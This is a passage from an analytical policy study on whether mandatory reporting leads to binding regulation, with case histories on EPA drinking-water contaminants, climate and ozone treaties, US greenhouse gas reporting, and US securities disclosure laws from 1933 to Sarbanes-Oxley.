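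For a single chemical such as PFOA, it is fairer to measure the time to regulation from the monitoring order, since no federal rule required suppliers to report PFOA before 2012. The longest delay came after the tests, when EPA took more than five years to decide whether to regulate it. The Safe Drinking Water Act sets no deadline for that decision, but it does set a timetable for the steps that follow, and EPA kept to it almost exactly.

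The link between reporting and regulation is stronger for drinking water than for toxic air emissions. The act requires EPA to consider the monitoring data, and EPA needs nationally representative data before it can decide whether to regulate a chemical. Monitoring was therefore close to a legal precondition for the PFOA standard, but it doesn't explain why EPA acted when it did. By 2020 members of Congress were alarmed about PFAS and had introduced bills that would have forced EPA to regulate PFOA and PFOS. Discoveries of contamination in many states had caused much of that alarm, so the monitoring may also have added to the political pressure.

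Perchlorate, a chemical used in rocket fuel and explosives, shows what can happen after a decision to regulate:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1998 | EPA puts perchlorate on its first candidate list |
| October 2008 | EPA provisionally decides not to regulate it |
| February 2011 | EPA decides to regulate it |
| August 2014 | The act's basic timetable for a final standard runs out |
| 2016 | The Natural Resources Defense Council sues over the delay |
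| June 2019 | EPA proposes a standard |
| July 2020 | EPA withdraws its 2011 decision |
| May 2023 | A federal appeals court overturns the withdrawal |
| January 2026 | EPA proposes a standard again |
| 21 May 2027 | Deadline for the final rule under a court-approved settlement |

If EPA meets the 2027 deadline, its perchlorate standard will arrive 29 years after the chemical was first listed and almost 13 years late. EPA changed its mind in 2011 and again in 2020, so more information did not settle the matter. When it withdrew its decision to regulate in 2020, EPA said that perchlorate did not occur often enough, or at high enough levels, to be a public health concern (National Law Review). The appeals court ruled that the act gave EPA no power to reverse a decision to regulate. One of the three judges disagreed with that reasoning but still found the withdrawal unlawful, partly because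 EPA had relied on "selectively updated data" about how common perchlorate was, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2023).

The ruling prompted the current perchlorate proposal. EPA is considering limits of 20, 40 or 80 micrograms per litre and expects only a small number of water systems to exceed them (EPA, 2026). It has also concluded that the benefits would not justify the costs, but that it must issue the rule anyway (SBA Office of Advocacy, *EPA Proposes Drinking Water Standard for Perchlorate*, 2026). Perchlorate is one of only three successes counted in the 7 percent rate.

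### When a refusal is the right answer

A low rate of regulation can be good news if tests mostly find clean water, as they did for some chemicals. EPA's *Announcement of Final Regulatory Determinations for Contaminants* (2026) covers nine contaminants that the agency declined to regulate in March 2026. Microcystins, toxins produced by algae, were the most widespread of the nine, and they exceeded EPA's health-based level in only 0.2 percent of water systems. Four of the others did not exceed EPA's health-based level in any system. By comparison, EPA estimates from the 2023 to 2025 tests that 7.8 percent of systems would exceed a federal maximum for PFAS (Water Online's *EPA Releases Final UCMR 5 Drinking Water Data For PFAS And Lithium* (2026)). The nine refusals look sensible on these figures. Congress also wanted EPA to be selective after seeing the effects of the quotas.

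But EPA has refused to regulate only 38 chemicals. It has made no final decision on about 170 of the 209, often because it lacks the data. In the latest round, it began with 81 contaminants or groups and dropped 46 at the first stage because they lacked enough information on health effects or occurrence. Further checks left 14 to assess against the legal test, and EPA decided whether to regulate nine. In the previous round, 84 contaminants lacked a suitable health assessment or national occurrence data. Without this information, nobody can say whether EPA would be right to refuse to regulate these chemicals.

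At the monitoring programme's rate of 30 contaminants every five years, testing once for everything EPA has listed would take about 35 years. EPA also can't order tests for a contaminant until it has a validated laboratory method and enough laboratories able to use it. Microplastics are on the draft sixth list, but PEER points out that EPA has not included them in its monitoring.

The legal test can also leave real contamination unregulated. In 2008 EPA declined to regulate 11 contaminants, saying that they were rarely detected at worrying levels or that the contamination was highly regional. A regional problem may be serious for the people who live there and still not justify a national standard. For some of the 11, including boron, EPA issued or revised health advisories, which are non-binding guidance for suppliers and states. This largely fits the substitute expectation.

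EPA has its own reasons to refuse to regulate a chemical when it is unsure. A refusal counts towards the minimum of five decisions, as a decision to regulate does, but creates no further work. Since the perchlorate ruling, EPA also cannot take back a decision to regulate, but it can reconsider a refusal whenever new evidence appears. For example, it refused to regulate 2,6-dinitrotoluene in 2008 and put it on the draft candidate list in 2026.

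## Climate reporting under the UN convention

Congress gave one agency both the test results for American drinking water and the power to set limits, but no agency has that role for the world's greenhouse gases. Governments report their own emissions, and a limit binds only the governments that accept it. They first agreed to report in the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change (UNFCCC) of May 1992, and adopted binding limits five and a half years later in the Kyoto Protocol. But those limits covered only some industrialised countries and did not start until 2008. In the Paris Agreement of 2015, governments went back to mandatory reporting, combined with targets that each country chooses.

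### What governments agreed to in 1992

Each country that joined the convention agreed to compile an inventory, an estimate of the greenhouse gases it emits and of those its forests absorb. Officials calculate much of the inventory by multiplying the tonnes of coal the country burned by the carbon dioxide each tonne gives off, and by making similar calculations for oil, gas, cement, cattle and other sources. Each country also agreed to send reports, known as national communications, on what it was doing about climate change.

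The duties were heaviest for about forty industrialised countries listed in the convention's Annex I, including Russia and much of Eastern Europe. According to the UNFCCC secretariat's guide *Caring for Climate* (2005), each of these countries had to submit its first report within six months of the convention taking effect there. Each must also submit an inventory every April, covering every year from 1990 to two years before the submission. Developing countries had three years to submit their first report, or longer if they were waiting for funding, and the poorest could report when they chose. Only 22 developing countries had submitted a first report with an inventory by 1999, but 123 had done so by April 2005.

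The convention also required the Annex I countries to adopt policies "with the aim of" bringing their emissions back to 1990 levels by 2000. This wording made adopting policies a procedural duty but did not make the 1990 level binding, so a government that adopted some policies and still emitted more in 2000 than in 1990 had not broken the treaty. European governments had wanted a firm target, but the United States, under George H. W. Bush, refused to accept one. As with the rollover ratings in the TREAD Act, the negotiators agreed on reporting when they could not agree on a limit.

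### From Berlin to Kyoto

The convention took effect in March 1994. A year later its members held their first conference, in Berlin, and concluded that the aim for 2000 was "not adequate". The secretariat's guide says governments knew when they adopted the convention that it would not be enough, and its text required the first conference to review the aim. The earliest national reports were due in September 1994, about six months before Berlin. These reports gave the delegates some figures to discuss, but governments had scheduled the review before any reports existed.

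The conference's Berlin Mandate opened talks on numerical emission limits for industrialised countries and ruled out new commitments for developing ones. The talks took two and a half years. UNFCCC's *Report of the Conference of the Parties on Its Third Session* (1998) records the result, which governments adopted in Kyoto on 11 December 1997. The industrialised countries together were to cut their emissions to at least 5 percent below 1990 levels over the years 2008 to 2012. Each had its own limit relative to its 1990 emissions, such as 92 percent for the European Union, 94 percent for Japan, 100 percent for Russia and 108 percent for Australia.

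| Measure | Starts with | Ends with | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adoption lag | Convention adopted, May 1992 | Kyoto Protocol adopted, December 1997 | 5 years 7 months |
| Data-to-rule lag | First national reports due, September 1994 | Kyoto Protocol adopted, December 1997 | 3 years 3 months |
| Compliance lag, to the start of the first period | Convention adopted, May 1992 | January 2008 | 15 years 8 months |
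| Compliance lag, to the end of the first period | Convention adopted, May 1992 | December 2012 | 20 years 8 months |

The last row is arguably the fairer measure of compliance. Kyoto capped each country's total emissions over five years, so a country that emitted too much in 2008 could make up for it by 2012.

Measuring the lag to the date of adoption makes treaties look too fast compared with statutes. The Clean Air Act Amendments became law on the day Bush signed them, but the Kyoto Protocol bound no government until 16 February 2005, after enough governments had ratified it. Measured to that date, the step from reporting to limits took 12 years and 9 months.

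### Why ratification took longer than negotiation

Governments took 22 months to bring the 1992 convention into force and more than seven years to do the same for the Kyoto Protocol. Part of the delay came from the protocol's incomplete rules. Countries could count some of the carbon that new forests absorb and could trade emission allowances, but most of the details were left for later. A government with large forests couldn't tell what its target would cost until it knew how much credit it would get for the trees. Negotiators gave themselves until a conference in The Hague in late 2000 to settle such questions, but the talks there broke down. They reached a political deal in Bonn in July 2001 and finished the rules in Marrakesh that autumn, nearly four years after adopting the protocol.

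The remaining three years were mostly spent waiting for Russia to ratify. The protocol could take effect only after ratification by at least 55 countries, including industrialised countries that had produced at least 55 percent of all industrialised countries' carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. The United States had produced about 36 percent and Russia about 17. In July 1997, before the Kyoto conference, the US Senate had voted 95 to 0 against any agreement that set limits for rich countries without new commitments for developing ones, an arrangement the Berlin Mandate had promised. President Clinton signed the protocol but never submitted it to the Senate, and President George W. Bush rejected it in March 2001.

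Without the United States, the other industrialised countries accounted for about 64 percent of the group's emissions. Without Russia as well, the share fell to about 47 percent, which was too little, so Russia could decide whether the protocol took effect. Its own target cost it almost nothing, because its emissions had fallen far below the 1990 level when Soviet industry collapsed. But it did not ratify until November 2004, some months after the European Union had agreed to terms for Russia's entry into the World Trade Organization.

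The contrast with the reporting treaty fits the expectation that reporting is easier to pass than a limit. By 2005 the convention had 189 members, including the United States. The expectation that a limit becomes easier to pass once reporting is in place fits less well. American senators had seen several years of inventories by 1997, and they objected over which other countries would have to cut emissions.

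### What the inventories contributed

Kyoto's limits were calculated from countries' emissions inventories. A country's allowance was its 1990 emissions multiplied by its target percentage, then by five because the limit covered five years. A country that emitted 100 million tonnes in 1990 and had a target of 92 percent could emit 460 million tonnes over the five years. (Former communist countries could choose a different base year, and any country could use 1995 for some industrial gases.) Without an agreed estimate for 1990, the percentage could not be converted into a limit. The ratification threshold also depended on 1990 emissions, and the Kyoto conference attached a table of that year's carbon dioxide emissions to its report for that purpose.

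The inventories also let governments check on each other. Emissions trading depended on this, since a country could otherwise have sold allowances for reductions it had never made. The European Environment Agency's *The EU reporting obligations under the United Nations Framework Convention* (2001) rates the convention's reporting system among the most developed of any international environmental agreement, crediting its fixed calendar, detailed guidelines and expert reviews.

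But the same study found serious gaps. The European Union had sent its annual inventory late every year before 2000 because member states were late with theirs, and some of what they sent was incomplete. The guidelines asked governments to describe their climate policies but gave them no common method for estimating what the policies achieved. If an inventory showed that a country's emissions had risen, readers couldn't tell from it whether a fuel tax had slowed the rise or whether a cold winter had caused it.

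Much of the system's rigour also came after Kyoto. Governments adopted a common reporting format in 1999, and in 2003 experts began annual reviews of every industrialised country's inventory. The protocol required each country with a target to have a national system for estimating emissions in place a year before the first period began. The European Environment Agency expected binding targets to make reliable tracking far more important to the EU. So the limits improved reporting at least as much as earlier reporting had helped prepare for them.

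The inventories are harder to credit with the decision to have limits at all. Governments got their reasons for acting mainly from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), a scientific body that assesses climate research and is separate from the convention. Its first report, in 1990, led to the talks on the convention, and UNFCCC credits its third, in 2001, with improving the mood of the negotiations over Kyoto's rules. The guide describes no comparable role for the inventories. Like the tests for PFOA in American tap water, they were more a precondition for limits than a reason to adopt them. Even the need for them was modest, because a rough figure for 1990 would have been enough to negotiate percentage limits, and most rich countries could have produced that figure from their energy statistics without a treaty.

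### Who was bound, and the return to reporting

Developing countries, including China and India, joined the Kyoto Protocol without emissions limits. The United States never joined. Australia stayed out until December 2007, and Canada, whose emissions were far above its target, announced in 2011 that it would withdraw. Japan, Russia and New Zealand declined to take on targets for a second period, from 2013 to 2020. The amendment setting limits for that period took effect only on its last day, 31 December 2020, because governments were slow to ratify it. The protocol also left emissions from international aviation and shipping to the UN agencies for those industries.

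The protocol did lead to limits on companies. In January 2005, six weeks before the protocol took effect, the European Union began capping carbon dioxide from power stations and large factories through a trading system, partly to meet its Kyoto target. That system has outlasted the Kyoto targets. If the compliance lag is measured to the start of the trading system instead of to 2008, it shortens to 12 years and 8 months, at least for European industry.

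Under the Paris Agreement, adopted in December 2015, each country must submit a target, replace it every five years, and report its emissions and progress under rules that are largely common to rich and poor countries. Each country chooses how ambitious its target is and, unlike under Kyoto, missing the target does not breach the agreement. The compliance committee cannot punish anyone. Paris is therefore a disclosure regime with a procedural duty attached, much like the 1992 convention, but it extends the serious reporting duties to developing countries.

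Kyoto's defenders can call the move to Paris a retreat, because Kyoto was enforceable in principle and Paris isn't. But Kyoto left out the largest emitters, so it could do little about global emissions even if every member complied, and by 2015 few governments outside Europe wanted another agreement like it. Reporting continued through each of these changes while the treaty limits did not, and this matters more for the link between disclosure and regulation than whether the move was a retreat.

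### The ozone treaties

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which companies used in spray cans, refrigerators and foam, are gases that destroy ozone high in the atmosphere. In the Vienna Convention of March 1985, governments promised to cooperate on research and exchange information, including production figures, but set no limit on CFCs. The Montreal Protocol, adopted two and a half years later in September 1987, froze industrialised countries' CFC consumption at the 1986 level from July 1989 and required them to halve it over the following decade. The compliance lag, from the convention to the freeze, was 4 years and 3 months, about a quarter of Kyoto's.

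The Vienna reports cannot have persuaded governments to agree to the cuts, because the convention took effect in September 1988, a year after the agreement. These dates therefore don't support the first-step expectation, although they appear to. Countries supplied their official baseline figures for 1986 only after joining the Montreal Protocol, so the data-to-rule lag is negative. Negotiators worked from industry's production figures and scientists' models of the atmosphere, which they would have had without the convention.

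Proposals for limits also predated the reporting duty. At Vienna, the United States, Canada and the Nordic countries wanted to ban CFCs in most spray cans, as the United States had done in 1978, while the European Community preferred a cap on production capacity. Neither side gave way, so governments signed the part they agreed on and resolved to negotiate a protocol on CFCs, if possible by 1987. The climate convention similarly planned a review in Berlin. Planning a next step may help explain why both treaties gained limits, but it doesn't explain why the climate treaty took so much longer.

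A common explanation for how quickly governments limited CFCs is that DuPont and a small number of other firms produced most of the world's supply, so governments only had to control a few dozen plants. Greenhouse gases come from burning fuel, clearing forests and raising cattle, which involve nearly every household and business. This difference is probably the most important one, and it made the ozone limits much easier to write and police. However, a small group of producers can also organise against a limit more easily than a large group can, and the CFC makers had done so for years.

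Substitutes are usually listed next, but the order of events is less clear-cut. Replacements for CFCs in spray cans were cheap and already on sale. For refrigerators, air conditioning and cleaning electronics, companies had candidates in 1987 but no commercial products, and they had spent little on finding them in the early 1980s, when regulation seemed unlikely. DuPont had said that it could develop substitutes within several years if governments gave it a reason to. The limits, or the expectation of them, therefore led companies to develop many of the substitutes. Some replacements turned out to be potent greenhouse gases, which Kyoto then had to cover.

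British scientists reported the sudden thinning of ozone over Antarctica in May 1985, two months after the Vienna conference, so the ozone hole cannot explain the convention but could explain the Montreal Protocol. Richard Benedick, who led the American delegation, later wrote that negotiators deliberately left the hole out of their discussions because nobody had yet established that CFCs caused it. It probably still influenced the public or ministers at home. The hole better explains why governments replaced the protocol's 50 percent cut with a complete phase-out in 1990, since scientists had tied it firmly to CFCs within months of the Montreal conference.

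Two other differences probably mattered as much. The United States wanted limits on ozone-depleting chemicals because its manufacturers already faced a ban on CFCs in spray cans, while their European competitors did not. The Montreal Protocol also restricted trade in CFCs with countries that stayed out, which gave reluctant governments a reason to join. Kyoto had no such penalty, and the United States, its largest potential member, opposed it.

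### Reporting and limits in the United States

The United States never accepted Kyoto's limits, but it later adopted both reporting requirements and limits for greenhouse gases at home. Because the two arrived together, their timing does not show that reporting led to the limits.

In April 2007 the Supreme Court ruled in *Massachusetts v. EPA* that greenhouse gases are air pollutants under the Clean Air Act. EPA could no longer claim it lacked the power to regulate them, and had to decide on scientific grounds whether they endangered the public. Eight months later, Congress ordered the agency, in a spending act for 2008, to make large emitters report their emissions. EPA issued the reporting rule in 2009. Data collection began in 2010, according to ESG Post's *US EPA extends greenhouse gas reporting deadline to October 2026*, and the first figures came out in early 2012.

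By then EPA had adopted limits. In December 2009 it concluded that greenhouse gases endanger public health and welfare and that vehicles contribute to the problem. This "endangerment finding" obliged it to set standards for new cars, which it did in spring 2010, almost two years before it published anything from the new programme. The programme mainly covers power plants, factories and fuel suppliers in any case. The ruling forced the decision, but an older reporting duty played a small part, because EPA used the national inventory it prepares for the UN convention to show how much vehicles emit.

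Power plants are an even clearer case. The Clean Air Act Amendments of 1990 required most of them to monitor and report their carbon dioxide emissions, but EPA set no national limit on those emissions until 2015. By then the data had been available for roughly two decades, and the rule still required a court ruling and an administration willing to issue it.

The reporting programme came closest to leading to a binding rule in 2022, when Congress ordered EPA to charge oil and gas companies for excess methane, using the emissions they reported. The charge was not a limit, because a company could pay and keep emitting, but it put a price on emissions that companies had previously only had to disclose. EPA's *Extending the Reporting Deadline Under the Greenhouse Gas Reporting Rule for 2025* (2026) records that in March 2025 Congress and President Trump cancelled the rule implementing the charge,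 and in July they postponed the charge itself to emissions reported for 2034 and later.

Most of the rest followed in 2026:

| Measure | Latest status |
|---|---|
| Endangerment finding and vehicle limits | Repealed 12 February 2026 |
| Most of the 2024 limits on power plants | Repealed 14 September 2026, effective 16 November |
| Remaining power-plant limits | Repeal proposed 14 September 2026 |
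| Reporting by large emitters | End of most reporting proposed September 2025, not final by mid-October 2026 |
| Emissions reports for 2025 | Deadline moved from March 2026 to 10 March 2027 |

EPA's *Rescission of the Greenhouse Gas Endangerment Finding* (2026) bases the first repeal on the argument that the Clean Air Act does not authorise the agency to regulate greenhouse gases from new vehicles. That argument is hard to reconcile with the 2007 ruling. Because reporting depended on the emissions limit in this case, the repeal also ended manufacturers' duty to measure and report these emissions, even for cars already built.

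The September repeal removed the limits on existing coal, oil and gas steam plants, and requirements for some new and modified plants to capture their carbon dioxide. The earliest deadline for existing coal plants was in 2030, so none of them had to meet one. EPA (2026) estimates that the repeal will save up to $310 billion, while repealing everything that remains would save only $370 million over twenty years. If those estimates are roughly right, complying with the remaining limits costs very little.

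The reporting programme is still law. About 8,000 sites reported 2.6 billion tonnes of emissions for 2023, according to Bloomberg Law's *Trump EPA to Stop Tracking Emissions From Biggest Polluters* (2025). EPA's proposal would permanently end reporting for 46 of the 47 emitter categories. In the last category, oil and gas, it would end reporting by local gas distributors and suspend it for everyone else until 2034, the year to which Congress postponed the methane charge. Oil and gas is treated separately because Congress made its reporting mandatory in the 2022 act, according to E&E News' *EPA delays greenhouse gas reporting requirement*. *EPA Regulatory Plan Signals Emissions Shift* (Jones, 2026) still listed the plan as a proposal on 13 October. Five days earlier, EPA had postponed the 2025 reports for a second time, partly so that companies could benefit from any changes it makes.

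When EPA proposed ending the programme, its main argument was that the programme "is not directly related to a potential regulation" (EPA, 2025). About eighteen months earlier, EPA had written in an analysis that it expected better figures to help policymakers "evaluate and consider future climate change policy decisions" (quoted by EDGI (2025), a group that tracks federal environmental data). This is a problem for anyone who defends disclosure as a first step, because opponents can call the reporting pointless until a limit depends on the data, and then they have a reason to attack both.

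The reporting companies were not the main force behind the proposal. Santarsiero (2026), in *Inside the Struggle to Dismantle America's Greenhouse Gas Data*, found that many oil and gas firms publicly asked EPA to keep the programme while lobbying to weaken its revised rules on measuring methane. An industry consultant predicted in 2025 that the new method could raise some companies' reported emissions by four to ten times, though another put the general increase at about 16 percent in 2026. *Governance by Transparency* would have predicted the lobbying, but not that a government would go further than most of the firms wanted. Ben-Shahar and Schneider's claim that disclosure mandates only ever expand fits this case even less well, whatever happens to the proposal, because the vehicle reporting has already ended.

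The United States' withdrawal from the Paris Agreement took effect in January 2026, and in the same month Trump ordered a withdrawal from the 1992 convention. A country leaves the convention one year after giving formal notice, so in early December 2026 the United States was still a member and still had to submit an inventory to the UN every April. It missed the 2025 deadline. If EPA ends the reporting programme, it will lose much of the plant-level data it has used to compile the inventory.

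## Company financial disclosure in the United States

The United States has required companies that sell new securities to the public to disclose their finances since 1933, and Congress and regulators have widened the duty many times. Investors use this information to decide what to buy, so the requirement has never needed planned regulation to justify it. By contrast, EPA argued for ending most greenhouse gas reporting because no planned regulation depended on it. Financial disclosure was also followed by binding rules, after between less than two years and 68 years, depending on which rule and starting date one uses.

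### Why Congress chose disclosure

By 1932 shares on the New York Stock Exchange had lost 83 percent of their value. *The Political Economy of Transparency* (Fung, Graham and Weil 2002) describes how congressional hearings uncovered inflated earnings, insider trading and secret deals at large banks. Officials in some states could already stop a company from selling securities they thought unsound. According to *The Administrative Origins of Mandatory Disclosure* (Platt 2024), the first federal bill, which the Senate passed, would have given the federal government a similar power to choose which companies could raise money, based on the merits of the business.

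Congress found the first bill too strict in some places and too lenient in others, according to the SEC Historical Society's *431 Days*. Felix Frankfurter, a Harvard law professor close to President Franklin Roosevelt, recruited three lawyers to draft a replacement that required only disclosure. They wrote it in April 1933, Congress passed it, and Roosevelt signed it on 27 May as the Securities Act.

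The main argument against government approval of securities, made by Roosevelt (1933) in *Message to Congress on Federal Supervision of Investment Securities*, was that the government should do nothing that people might take as a guarantee. If officials approved a share and it then collapsed, buyers could blame the officials. Approval would also have been an enormous job. William O. Douglas, a law professor who later chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), favoured federal control over who could sell securities, but admitted in *Protecting the Investor* (1934) that an agency with that power would have to supervise every kind of business and would be larger than any federal bureau of the time.

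Under the 1933 Act, a company that wanted to sell new securities to the public had to file a detailed statement about its business and finances and give buyers a shorter version. The penalties for errors were severe. James Landis, one of the Act's three drafters, gave an example in *Should the Federal Securities Act of 1933 be Modified* of a bond that sold for $100 but would have sold for $90 if the company had described its assets correctly. If the price later fell to $30 for unrelated reasons, a buyer who sold at that price could recover the full $70. Landis defended this as a deterrent. Congress softened the penalties a few weeks later, in the Securities Exchange Act of 6 June 1934.

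The Securities Exchange Act of 1934 extended disclosure to companies whose shares already traded on an exchange and required them to keep the information up to date with annual and other reports. It also created the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which took over administering the disclosure rules from the Federal Trade Commission and gained the power to set accounting rules.

### The limits that came with it

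Both acts did more than require disclosure. The 1933 Act made it illegal to lie when selling a security, whether or not the company had to register it. The 1934 Act banned several ways of manipulating prices, such as trading with oneself to make a share look popular. It also ordered the Federal Reserve to limit how much investors could borrow to buy shares, and barred directors and senior officers from betting against their own company's stock. *Securities Regulation*, an encyclopedia article, describes a compromise in which Congress left other disputed trading practices for the SEC to investigate and regulate.

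The single year between the first act and the second is a doubtful measure of the adoption lag. Roosevelt had asked for a law on the exchanges in March 1933, before any company had filed anything, so the filings did not give Congress the idea. The borrowing limits also applied to share trading, which was not the subject of the 1933 reports on companies issuing shares.

The people behind the 1933 Act expected more laws to follow. Roosevelt called it "but one step", to be followed by laws on the exchanges and on the conduct of company officers. Frankfurter, quoted by Fung and colleagues, called it a "modest first installment of legislative controls". Douglas, who was less patient, granted that experts would read the filings and that their judgement would affect prices, which would help investors who read nothing. But he thought disclosure "secondary" in any serious programme of control, because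 it did not change managers' power or the way they financed their companies.

Without a new law, officials soon made the system work more like one that required approval. By statute, a company's filing took effect after 20 days unless the agency began formal proceedings. When the first filings arrived in July 1933, the staff reported material faults in all of them. Baldwin Bane, the official in charge, wrote to every company, listing the faults, inviting it to correct them, and implying that the agency would otherwise take formal action. Platt argues that this contradicted the act, but it became routine, and by 1941 the agency sent such letters about at least four-fifths of filings. Many people came to believe that the agency was judging the investments themselves, and Platt thinks it occasionally did. Officially, a company could still sell a terrible investment as long as its filing described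 the investment accurately.

### Investment trusts, 1935 to 1940

An investment trust, or investment company, pools savers' money and invests it in other companies' securities. Americans had put about $7 billion into these trusts by 1940, when the trusts' assets were worth about $4 billion. Douglas had listed investment trusts among the businesses the Securities Act would hardly trouble. A new trust's affairs were simple, so it could file an honest and accurate statement even if it was a bad investment.

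In August 1935, in a law mainly about electricity and gas holding companies, Congress ordered the SEC to study investment trusts and investment companies. By the end of 1937, about 700 trusts and companies and 400 investment advisers had answered the SEC's questionnaires. Its accountants also inspected the books of about 100 companies, and it held public hearings on 250, at which the companies could cross-examine witnesses. The record of the hearings filled 33,000 pages. The first part of the report reached Congress in June 1938. Healy (1940), in *Statement of Robert E. Healy, Commissioner, Securities and Exchange Commission*, blamed the delay partly on the loss of two of the study's leaders. One had resigned because of ill health and another had died, which left a third man doing all three jobs.

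A bill followed in March 1940. Investment companies objected to parts of it during four weeks of hearings, then spent about five weeks redrafting it with the SEC. Roosevelt signed the Investment Company Act on 22 August 1940, almost exactly five years after Congress had ordered the study and two years and two months after the first report. Its main provisions took effect that November, so the compliance lag was a little over five years.

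The act required at least 40 percent of a company's directors to be independent of its managers and investment advisers. A new company needed $100,000 in capital before it could sell shares to the public, and anyone convicted of securities fraud in the previous ten years needed the SEC's permission to run one. The act also restricted companies' borrowing and their deals with insiders.

Reporting probably did more to cause the limit here than in any other case so far. The statute, U.S. Congress' *An Act To provide for the registration and regulation of investment companies* (1940), opens with findings based on the SEC's reports. No new crash had forced Congress to act. The Senate Committee on Banking and Currency's *Investment Company Act of 1940 and Investment Advisers Act of 1940* (1940) drew much of its data from the study and concluded that "publicity alone" could not end the abuses.

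That conclusion also counts against ordinary disclosure. Investment companies had registered $2.2 billion of common stock under the Securities Act by the end of 1939, more than half the total for all companies. Yet some of the worst abuses happened while the SEC was studying the industry. Many other investment companies had never come under the 1933 or 1934 Acts. An investigation with hearings and inspectors persuaded Congress, which had ordered the investigation because it already suspected a problem.

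Even an investigation did not always lead to a law. Healy recalled that New York's attorney general had investigated investment trusts some years earlier and recommended legislation, but the state legislature had not acted. The federal bill had the advantage of the industry's support. Industry representatives told the Senate committee that they wanted an end to the uncertainty about future rules and hoped regulation would help them attract investors.

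### Foreign bribes, 1974 to 1977

In the early 1970s, American law did not prohibit American companies from bribing foreign officials. The Watergate investigations found that companies had made illegal contributions to President Nixon's 1972 campaign, some of them from secret funds. When the SEC looked into how the companies had hidden the money from shareholders, it found that some had used similar funds to pay foreign officials. SEC Actions' *The Origins of the FCPA* stresses that the SEC's cases concerned what shareholders knew, not whether the payments were proper. In a speech in May 1976, an SEC commissioner dated the disclosure programme to January 1974 and answered critics who thought the agency was using it to set standards of business morality.

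The critics had a point, because the SEC's voluntary disclosure programme required more than information. To take part, a company had to investigate itself, commit to ending the payments, adopt a policy on them and file a public report, according to JD Supra's *The Origins of the FCPA*. The SEC Historical Society's *Wrestling with Reform* reports that companies that did so usually escaped prosecution. Under the definitions used here, the programme was a disclosure regime with procedural duties, and it came close to a ban on the payments for companies that joined.

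By 12 May 1976, when the SEC sent its report to the Senate, 95 companies had revealed improper payments abroad, according to Corporate Compliance Insights. In September 1977, a House committee put the number at more than 400, with payments of well over $300 million.

Congress then had to choose between more disclosure and a limit, and the first-step and substitute expectations differ on which it would choose. Senator Frank Church wanted companies to disclose their foreign payments, and supporters of this approach thought a ban would be unenforceable. Senator William Proxmire wanted to make the bribes a crime. The Senate preferred Proxmire's approach, and President Carter signed the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act on 19 December 1977. The act banned the bribes and also required companies to keep accurate books, which the SEC had asked for. The ban applied immediately, so the adoption and compliance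 lags were both 3 years and 11 months, counted from the start of the programme.

The admissions mattered because they made bribery look common. Without them, Congress could have treated the best-known offender, the aircraft maker Lockheed, as an exception. But Lockheed's payments to politicians in Japan and elsewhere were already a major scandal, and Watergate had prompted the SEC's enquiries. Congress could also have passed a weaker law, since a disclosure bill was already before the Senate. The admissions probably helped the ban win, but Congress might have acted without them.

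The ban has also been partly rolled back. In February 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to pause enforcement, and the department resumed it under narrower guidelines that June.

### Mortgage lending, 1975 to 1977

The Home Mortgage Disclosure Act became law on 31 December 1975. It required banks to report the number and value of the home loans they made in each neighbourhood, so that the public could see whether they were refusing to lend in poor or Black areas, a practice called redlining. The Community Reinvestment Act followed 21 months later, on 12 October 1977, and gave banks a duty to help meet the credit needs of the communities where they did business. That adoption lag would be among the shortest in any of the seven histories, but there are two problems with it.

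Lawmakers had seen very little data when Congress passed the second law. The disclosure act took effect 180 days after it was signed, so the figures had been available for at most 15 months. Banks did not have to report borrowers' race or income, or the applications they had turned down. Nobody collected the figures centrally, so anyone who wanted them had to ask at the bank's offices. The first figures may have given the bill's supporters some examples, but they could hardly have shown a national pattern.

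According to Fung and colleagues, groups led by the Chicago activist Gale Cincotta had already documented banks' retreat from inner-city neighbourhoods. Campaigners in Illinois, California and Massachusetts had also won state reporting rules before the federal disclosure act. Local disclosure may therefore have contributed more than the federal law did. The same campaign pressed for both federal acts, and Proxmire championed both in the Senate, so the first looks more like an earlier success for that campaign than a cause of the second.

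The other problem is that the Community Reinvestment Act was barely a limit, since it set no minimum amount of lending. It was closer to a procedural duty, because it required regulators to examine each bank's record and consider it when the bank applied to merge or expand. The Federal Reserve did not refuse a merger on these grounds until 1989, more than 13 years after the disclosure act.

The data became more useful after the second law. In 1988 two reporters at the *Atlanta Journal-Constitution* used it to document redlining across the city. In 1989 Congress added applicants' race, sex and income to the data, and in 1992 the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston published a study finding that race strongly influenced lending decisions. Campaigners cited banks' figures when asking regulators to block mergers. Banks promised $8.8 billion in community lending and investment between 1977 and 1991,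 and more than $1.09 trillion between 1992 and 2000. Better data was only part of the reason for the increase, because a wave of mergers gave campaigners much of their leverage. But disclosure seems to have done more in this case to strengthen an existing rule than to produce it.

Reporting laws do not always pass easily. Banks fought the disclosure act, and it survived the Senate by 47 votes to 45.

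### Enron and the choice of starting point

Enron, an energy trading company, went bankrupt on 2 December 2001 after hiding huge losses in partnerships that did not appear on its balance sheet. It had filed the reports that the 1934 Exchange Act required, but they were misleading, and its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had approved the accounts. WorldCom, a telecommunications company, collapsed in another accounting scandal the following summer. President George W. Bush signed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act on 30 July 2002, within eight months of Enron's bankruptcy and 68 years after the Exchange Act.

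Much of Sarbanes-Oxley concerned the quality of disclosure. It required chief executives to certify their companies' accounts, for instance, and created a board to inspect auditors. But it also set limits, barring auditors from selling most kinds of consulting to the companies they audited and barring companies from making most kinds of personal loans to their own executives.

The limit on auditors' consulting work had a shorter history, coming 20 months after a rule that required companies to publish what they paid their auditors. The SEC had proposed tight restrictions on consulting in 2000, but accounting firms lobbied against them, and that November the agency settled for milder restrictions and the fee rule. Enron reported paying Andersen $25 million for its 2000 audit and $27 million for other work that year. After the bankruptcy, critics used those figures to argue that Andersen had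 too much to lose by challenging its client. Enron's collapse clearly triggered the change, but the fee disclosures helped show which limit to adopt.

The table compares the time to binding regulation from the two starting dates. The general law is the 1933 Act for investment companies and the 1934 Act for bribery and auditing.

| Later rule | From the general law | From the narrower reporting duty | From the first data under that duty |
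|---|---|---|---|
| Investment Company Act, August 1940 | 7 years 3 months | 5 years, from the 1935 study order | 2 years 2 months |
| Foreign bribery ban, December 1977 | 43 years 6 months | 3 years 11 months, from the 1974 programme | 1 year 7 months, from the SEC's 1976 report |
| Community Reinvestment Act, October 1977 | Not applicable | 1 year 9 months, from the mortgage disclosure act | 15 months at most |
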